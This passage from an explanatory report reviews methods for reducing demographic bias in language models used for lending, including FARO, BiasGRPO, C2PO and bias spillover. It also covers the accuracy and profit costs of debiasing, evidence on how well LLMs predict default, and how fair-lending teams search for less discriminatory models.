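- **Equalised odds:** the average of p should be equal across groups, both among pairs that the model ranks correctly and among pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** demographic parity within each subgroup, such as an age group.

These names come from measures of decisions, but here they describe how well the reward model predicts preferences. Suppose raters see the same 100 applications under two sets of names and prefer "approve" for 90 in group A and 50 in group B. A reward model that gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.8 every time has a parity gap of zero, yet it favours approval for 90 applications in group A and 50 in group B. FARO could stop a reward model from learning one group's preferences badly, but not from learning a prejudice accurately. For loans, a developer would have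 to constrain the probability of approval itself.

Choi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap that remains in the reward model after training with their method. The bound shrinks with more rounds of training and more data from the smallest group, but halving the part due to limited data takes four times as many examples. The proof also assumes that the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, which neural network losses generally are not.

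A second theorem states that a language model trained with a FARO reward model will be no less fair, apart from a small error, than one trained with an ordinary reward model. It does not guarantee that the model will be fairer. The proof also assumes that a smaller gap in the reward always means a smaller gap in behaviour, and the loan example shows how that can fail. An even-handed reward would leave A at 0.9 and B at 0.8, because it multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor. A reward biased towards B by the right amount would cancel the starting model's bias and bring both to 0.9.

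Another result shows that fine-tuning can widen a gap by at most √(2 × KL divergence) compared with the starting model. This limit is loose, since the divergence of 0.37 in the earlier example would allow the gap to grow by 86 percentage points. The last result shows that best possible compromises between accuracy and fairness exist, but not that any would satisfy a lender.

The experiments are more encouraging. The first used US census data on employment, a conventional prediction task rather than a test of written answers:

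| | Ordinary training | Parity option | Equalised-odds option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Parity gap | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.073 |

The parity option cut the parity gap by about four-fifths without lowering accuracy, but left the equalised-odds gap almost unchanged. The starting parity gap is uncertain by 0.026 either way.

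For language models, the researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records raters' demographics, and tested them on BBQ. With Google's Gemma 2 2B, the parity option lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Two other small models improved less, and the equalised-odds option helped least in all three. The reward model picked among multiple-choice answers in this test, so the result gives little evidence of how much fairness carries over when a language model learns from the reward and writes its own answers.

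Choi and colleagues also adapt the penalty to DPO, where it compares the average implied preference probabilities of different groups. Their benchmark results come from the reward-model version.

### BiasGRPO and C2PO

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) argue that models learn too little from DPO because it uses only a fixed set of answers. GRPO instead ranks answers that the model writes during training, four per prompt in this paper. Even if all four are biased, the least biased still gets a positive signal, so nobody has to define a perfect answer.

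The researchers trained Phi-2 on about 21,000 prompts. They trained their reward model on rankings of sentences by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. GRPO outperformed both DPO (in its IPO form) and an older reinforcement learning algorithm on every benchmark. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions also rose.

Some of that advantage may come from the reward model rather than the algorithm, since DPO did not use one. The reward model was also trained partly on BBQ sentences, and BBQ was one of the tests. Like DPO, GRPO never compares the answers about A with those about B, which is a weakness for lending.

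*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) kept pairs of preferred and rejected answers but made the rejected ones more informative. GPT-4o wrote sound reasoning for each question, then rewrote it to rely on a stereotype, for example by assuming that a doctor is male. The two versions therefore differ mainly in the stereotyped reasoning that the model should unlearn.

C2PO also changes the loss. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the sound reasoning, measured per token so that length does not matter. The loss is:

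λ × (−log σ(m)) + (1 − λ) × max(0, δ − m)²

The first term resembles DPO, and its gradient shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. The second term keeps pushing the margin, m, up until it reaches a set value, δ. A fixed weight, λ, balances the two terms. If δ is 2 and m is 1, the gradient with respect to m has a magnitude of 0.27 for the first term and 2 for the second, before weighting.

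On BBQ, Llama 2 13B reached 97.5% accuracy after C2PO and 50.4% after DPO, with bias scores of 3.6 and 5.6 respectively. The accuracy gap was much smaller for a DeepSeek model, which scored 99.3% after C2PO and 91.2% after DPO. The training data drew on BBQ, so these results overstate how well C2PO would do on an unfamiliar task. On WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes that was not in the training data, accuracy stayed near 50% with every method.

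The two studies disagree on how GRPO compares with DPO. In Feng and colleagues' tests on BBQ, GRPO left the Llama model more biased than DPO did, but left the DeepSeek model less biased. A lender could not safely choose a method from these rankings without testing it on its own model.

A related approach does not change the language model's parameters. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), the model produces several chains of reasoning for the same decision, and a reward model scores each step for bias. The method then gives more weight to answers from the fairer chains. This would suit a lender that cannot retrain its model, as long as the model's bias shows in its reasoning, which it often did not in the hiring experiments described earlier.

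### Bias spillover

Training a model to reduce one bias can affect others. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) call this bias spillover in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models, then tested for bias on other characteristics.

The researchers built their pairs from 3,847 BBQ questions about gender. In one example, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. The correct answer is "not answerable" because the text doesn't include that information. The researchers made two pairs from each question by matching the correct answer with each of the wrong ones.

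Accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions combined improved for every characteristic in every model, but separate results for the two types showed losses. The table shows accuracy before and after training for questions about physical appearance, which the training did not cover.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
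| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

Llama also did worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0). But accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose in all three models, by 11.6 points for Llama.

The pattern suggests that training made the models more likely to name a person, which helps when the text supports an answer and hurts when it does not. Lower accuracy on ambiguous questions does not necessarily mean the models stereotype more, because BBQ counts naming any person as a mistake on those questions, even one who defies the stereotype. The study also has no control model trained on unrelated pairs, so further training of any kind, rather than the focus on gender, could have caused the losses.

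Mistral's results are also harder to compare because its answers often did not follow the required format before training. After training, it gave 4% to 11% more valid answers, depending on the characteristic, which probably accounts for part of its improvement.

Ambiguous questions are like a loan application with a missing document, where the right response is to ask for more information. If training made a lending model more likely to decide such cases without asking, the model could rely on assumptions about applicants in place of the missing information, and a test using only complete applications would not detect this.

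### What a loan version would need

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on demographic bias in loan decisions or financial advice. Nam and Demszky suggest résumé screening and medical triage as other uses, but not credit. The closest financial work is *Fin-Ally* (2025), which used DPO to make an advice chatbot more neutral and polite. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the responses for the preference pairs, and two financial experts checked them. *Fin-Ally* evaluates the chatbot by comparing its answers with expert advice, which does not test whether a man and a woman with the same finances would get the same answer.

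Debiasing-DPO looks like the best candidate for loan decisions because it trains the model not to be influenced by a specific detail and checks that the model can still tell good cases from bad ones. But a lender that can delete the detail gets the target answer without training, so the method would be useful mainly for proxies that have to stay in the prompt.

Some training data already exists. The mortgage applications that Agarwal and colleagues paired by neighbourhood include 3,744 from Hispanic areas, 2,446 from Asian areas and 2,183 from Black areas. Lenders denied all of them, so there are no repayment records to use as true labels. A developer would need to add loans with known outcomes, such as the HMDA records that Elzayn and colleagues matched to loan-servicing data. Outcomes would still be missing for applicants whom every lender refused, a gap that Nam and Demszky did not face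 because they had an expert's score for every lesson.

Changing only a label or a name also leaves other proxies in place. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives postcodes, employment sectors and education as examples, and matches real people from different groups who have similar finances. These matches are more realistic than edited copies, but the matched people may differ in risk in ways the data does not record. Edited copies avoid this problem, so they are better for training, where the developer wants to isolate one signal. Matched applicants could provide an additional test afterwards.

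A convincing experiment would train the model on some signals of race and test it on others, using applications it had not seen. It would measure the approval gap, overall approval rates, interest rates and denial reasons, and repeat the tests for age, sex and other protected characteristics in case the training also affected those. It would also include a control model trained on unrelated preference pairs.

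Pairs for financial advice would need more care, because some personal details should change the answer. A developer could label as preferred the share allocation that a model recommends when the prompt does not mention gender. But if every pair taught the model to ignore clients' personal details, it might also ignore a client's wish to avoid interest or need to retire early. The training set would also have to include pairs in which the preferred answer takes such details into account.

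## What reducing bias costs in accuracy and profit

Whether reducing bias lowers a lender's accuracy or profit depends on what causes the gap between groups. Suppose a model marks down Black applicants, even though race doesn't help predict repayment once the rest of the application is taken into account. The markdown makes the model's predictions worse, so removing it should not reduce accuracy or profit. But a model can also approve fewer Black applicants because their measured risk is higher on average, as Bhutta and colleagues found among mortgage applicants. Equal approval rates would then require the lender to make riskier loans in one group or refuse safer ones in the other, which usually reduces profit.

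### Removing a penalty for race

Bowen and colleagues also used their test of withholding race to check whether repayment records justified GPT-4 Turbo's higher interest rates for Black borrowers. For the test, they had matched HMDA data to Freddie Mac's loan records for a sample of 1,000 approved loans, so they could compare the model's rates with lenders' actual rates and borrowers' later payments.

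The table shows how much higher rates were for Black borrowers, in basis points. The lenders' figures are spreads over the average rate offered to low-risk borrowers at the time, because mortgage rates rose from 3.22% to 6.42% during 2022. The controls are credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio.

| | Gap without controls | Gap with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 |
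| Model, race not stated | 30 | 5.5 |
| Model, race stated | 68 | 43 |

With controls, the gap was statistically significant only when race was stated. Before controls, Black borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely than others to fall 30 days behind on payments. After controls, they were 2.5 points less likely, but neither difference was significant. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the model's penalty is inconsistent with maximising profit.

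Judging by the published averages, the sample included only about 56 Black borrowers, and the margin of error on the 2.5-point difference is more than 8 points either way. The result is too imprecise to establish that the groups repay equally, but it is evidence against a penalty as large as the model's. The extra 43 basis points are close to the 46 that the model added when a credit score was one standard deviation lower. Borrowers with scores that much lower were about 7 points more likely to fall behind. Black borrowers would therefore have to be roughly 6.5 points more likely to fall behind than others with the same finances to justify the penalty, and that figure is just outside the margin of error.

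The sample also cannot show how much closing the approval gap would cost, because it includes only approved loans. If lenders had held Black applicants to a stricter standard, the Black borrowers they approved would be unusually low-risk. Repayment rates could then be similar among borrowers of different races even if they would have differed among all applicants. The Freddie Mac data also exclude loans from the government-backed programmes that many Black borrowers use.

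In Elzayn and colleagues' larger dataset, by contrast, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same credit score, so a model that ignores race may lose a little accuracy. Lenders have to accept that loss anyway, because they cannot legally use race as a predictor.

The most direct test would compare how well the model's rates predict missed payments when the prompt includes race and when it doesn't. Bowen and colleagues report these results only for prompts without race. Outside lending, Debiasing-DPO reduced bias in ratings of teachers without making the ranking worse, as one would expect when the detail being removed is only noise.

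### Equal approval when measured risk differs

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%, to measure the cost of narrowing an approval gap. The models were conventional statistical models, not language models, but the same trade-off applies to any system that ranks applicants by risk.

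Alcarva measured accuracy by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and one AUC point is 0.01.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, had an AUC of 0.734. Its approval ratio was 0.67 for a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status, although the model did not use sensitive characteristics. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its approval ratio was lower, at 0.58.

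Alcarva then tried reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B would repay. Reweighing counts each repayer in B as 1.17 people and each defaulter in B as 0.75. In A, repayers count as 0.875 and defaulters as 1.5. Both groups then appear to repay 70% of the time, so the model tends to rely less on details that distinguish them. Predictions get worse to the extent that those details helped predict default.

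Reweighing raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the first one's output, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. The debiased model was less accurate than the ordinary neural network but more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression, so a lender still using logistic regression could have both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap by switching to it.

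These results come from one lender. A ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule, but approval rates are still unequal. The predicted probabilities may also be poor. The logistic regression's Brier score, the average squared error of its predictions, was 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 it would have scored by predicting the 15.2% default rate for everyone. A model can rank applicants well and still get the probabilities wrong, which matters to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

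### From accuracy to profit

The profit lost with a one-point drop in AUC varies, because it depends on which applicants the change affects. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on each default. It breaks even on applicants with a 10% risk of default and approves everyone below that. Approving someone with an 11% risk loses $100 on average (0.89 × $1,000 − 0.11 × $9,000), while approving someone with a 20% risk loses $1,000. The first steps towards equal approval rates therefore cost little, because they involve applicants close to the cut-off, but the last steps can be expensive.

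Kozodoi and colleagues, who compared fairness methods by lenders' profit on real credit data, also found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. Reducing bias might even raise profit where a lender has misjudged a group. For example, Coots and colleagues found higher returns on loans to women, which suggests that the lender was passing up profitable loans to them. Average returns are only a rough guide, though, because the next woman approved may be riskier than the average one.

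Samad and colleagues, who work for the National Fair Housing Alliance or with its researchers, cite the alliance's earlier work on mortgage models. In that work, a method called distribution matching reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without lowering accuracy. The alliance campaigns for fair housing, so an independent replication would be valuable.

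### How well language models predict default

A lender that replaces its scoring model with a language model may lose more accuracy from the switch than from any correction for bias. The idea of using language models for credit scoring dates back to at least 2023, when Feng, Dai and others trained a model called CALM for the task, but models from that period are now long out of date.

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. A language model needs each row of a table as text, so they tried several formats, including a plain list of labels and values. The GReaT format used phrases such as "age is 32, sex is female", and LIFT used a full sentence about the applicant.

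With the default format, no language model beat logistic regression, and most did no better than a rule that approved or refused everyone. Other formats helped some models on some datasets, but more natural wording did not consistently help. A chart by Azime and colleagues shows that a few models modestly beat logistic regression without solved examples in the prompt, such as with the GReaT format on the Ghanaian data, although the paper concludes that every model did worse. Adding two to eight solved examples improved F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6% but sometimes widened the gap between men and women.

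The fairness results are hard to interpret because the datasets are small, with 614 to 1,451 applications each and only a fifth of those used for testing. The largest difference between men's and women's approval rates among people with good outcomes was 17 percentage points, for Gemma-2 27B on the American data, where a model that guessed at random had a difference of 35 points. Llama 3 8B had no gap in any country, but a model that gave everyone the same answer would also have no gap.

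In *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era*, Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues (2025) at the credit information company CRIF tested GPT-4o with far more examples on the same set of 1,000 German loans. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80. GPT-4o reached 0.67 to 0.74 with 50 or 250 solved examples in its prompt, depending on the format and how the researchers chose the examples.

In some tests, the examples were the past borrowers most similar to the applicant. Averaging the outcomes of the 50 most similar borrowers gave an AUC of 0.80, while GPT-4o, given the same 50 cases, reached at most 0.74. About 30% of the loans were high risk, so predicting 30% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.21. None of the eight versions of GPT-4o produced probabilities that scored better. However, seven of the eight had a smaller error-rate gap between men and women than logistic regression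 did.

Newer studies find the same ordering. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.72 for a language model on credit card defaults and 0.79 for a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. The language model caught 47% of defaulters, more than any other single model. But that share depends on each model's cut-off for predicting default, and a lender could raise the random forest's share by moving its cut-off. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked a GPT model to act as the borrower and predict repayment. With a simple prompt, the GPT model did worse on all three measures than conventional machine learning, which had an AUC of only 0.64 on loan outcomes.

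The best evidence on current models comes from payment data rather than loans. *VRLLM* (November 2026) had several generations of leading models score 10,000 transactions without any training for the task. Results improved with each generation, and GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors, but no model caught any target cases at the low false-alarm rate required for production use. It is therefore still unknown how well a model released in late 2026 would predict loan defaults, though the 2025 results probably understate it.

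A language model trained on past outcomes can still be less accurate than conventional methods. In *V4FinBench* (2026), a trained Llama 3 8B predicted company bankruptcies with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.995 for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so larger or newer models may do better, and results for companies may not hold for consumers. The accuracy that language models have to match is also rising. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, a model pretrained on tables rather than text, beat one of the strongest conventional methods on 13 of 14 default datasets.

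Bowen and colleagues' results seem more favourable to language models. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates predicted missed payments better than the rates lenders had charged. But the model's rates had no significant predictive value once the researchers controlled for credit score. Most of their predictive value seems to have come from credit score, which lenders already rely on most.

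### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Such alternatives often exist because many models can predict repayment about equally well while making mistakes about different people. If two models both have an AUC of 0.75, but the first has an approval ratio of 0.70 and the second 0.82, the lender can choose the second without losing overall accuracy.

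The simplest search, called drop-one analysis, removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap shrinks without much loss of accuracy. A wider search also varies the model's settings and may produce thousands of candidate models. Samad and colleagues recommend also comparing different types of model, such as logistic regression and decision trees, before fine-tuning any of them. They argue that this is affordable for lenders that cannot run a large search.

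### What fair-lending teams do

Black and colleagues give the most detailed account of how American lenders carry out these searches. They conducted their interviews before the CFPB's 2026 rule, so lenders' practices may have changed since.

Lenders first sort models by risk. The closer a model is to a decision about a consumer, the more testing it gets, and models used to approve or price loans usually get a full disparate-impact review. Teams check whether each input is a proxy for a protected characteristic, and some keep lists of inputs that modellers may use freely (green), must justify (yellow) or cannot use (red). They then compare groups using approval ratios or differences in average scores. For loans other than mortgages, many teams estimate race from surnames and addresses. One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

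Lenders have no standard for how much accuracy to give up to reduce bias. Some firms choose the fairest model within 1% to 2% of the best performance, while others accept no loss at all. One interviewee complained of modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Alcarva's reweighed model, which lost 1.1 AUC points, would be acceptable under a 2% limit but not a 1% limit. Another interviewee said that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% to 5% as conditions change before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a strong objection to a zero-loss rule, though a firm could answer that it tolerates gradual decline only because retraining is expensive.

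Fair-lending teams advise on these choices, but business executives usually make them. If they keep a model with a large gap, the firm writes a justification for regulators that lists the model's inputs, performance, test results and any alternatives it rejected. Common justifications are that an alternative would reduce profit, or that the inputs are standard in the industry. One lender accepts a gap if the model's predicted default rate for each group matches that group's past rate. A match shows that the model does not exaggerate the difference between groups on average, but a fairer model may still have been available. Another lender often skips statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data because it is not sure what it would change in response to the results.

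Legal caution also limits the search. Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build models, because using it in development might count as disparate treatment. Some modellers learn that their model failed but do not see the results that would help them fix it. Methods such as reweighing and adversarial debiasing use group membership during training, so many firms avoid them and rely on drop-one analysis, which several interviewees consider inadequate for complex models. At least one firm had used an adversarial method and found it much more effective. Others use demographic data only to choose among finished models, which their lawyers find easier to accept.

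Outside pressure can change lenders' decisions. In *Enforcing Fair Lending*, Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026) studied legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and found that lenders denied significantly fewer Black applicants after settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers. This drop offset the earlier gap between those banks and their competitors, and other banks in the same city also appeared to change their decisions.

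### Why the search is harder for a language model

With a conventional scorecard, the lender tests one fixed formula. A language model's decisions also depend on the prompt, the format of the application, any examples the model is given and the sampling settings, so the lender has to test the whole combination. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, warn that current tests can pass systems that discriminate once deployed.

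A lender can easily create new prompts by rewriting a sentence or deleting a line, without retraining the model. But a search over many prompts will find some that look fair by luck. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true approval gap of 5 percentage points, and chance moves each measured gap by about 1 point. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 2.5 points. The lender would discover that the chosen prompt's true gap is larger only by testing it again on new applications.

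Randomness adds to the problem. Bowen and colleagues used the settings meant to make GPT-4 Turbo's answers repeatable, but OpenAI does not guarantee identical output even then, so the model could approve a borderline applicant on one run and refuse the same applicant on the next. A lender would need to run each application several times during testing and decide which answer would count once the model was in use.

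The search's results can also go out of date even if the lender changes nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, for example, grew within three months. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the version it tested, but one that pays for access to a commercial model has to repeat the search whenever the developer changes or withdraws the model.

Accuracy is also hard to measure when a model answers only "approve" or "deny". Those answers don't rank applicants, so the lender cannot calculate an AUC or see the effect of a slightly different cut-off. Lavecchia and colleagues solved this by using the probability GPT-4o assigned to each answer, but some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. *VRLLM* asked models for a score from 1 to 1,000, but concluded that the models needed training on the task to produce sufficiently fine-grained scores.

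A lender considering a language model for underwriting should also include its existing scorecard in the search for less discriminatory alternatives. Azime and colleagues recommend keeping a well-tested conventional model as the baseline until a language model clearly beats it on both accuracy and fairness. If the scorecard predicts repayment better and has a smaller gap between demographic groups, it is the less discriminatory alternative, and the lender would have trouble explaining why it switched.
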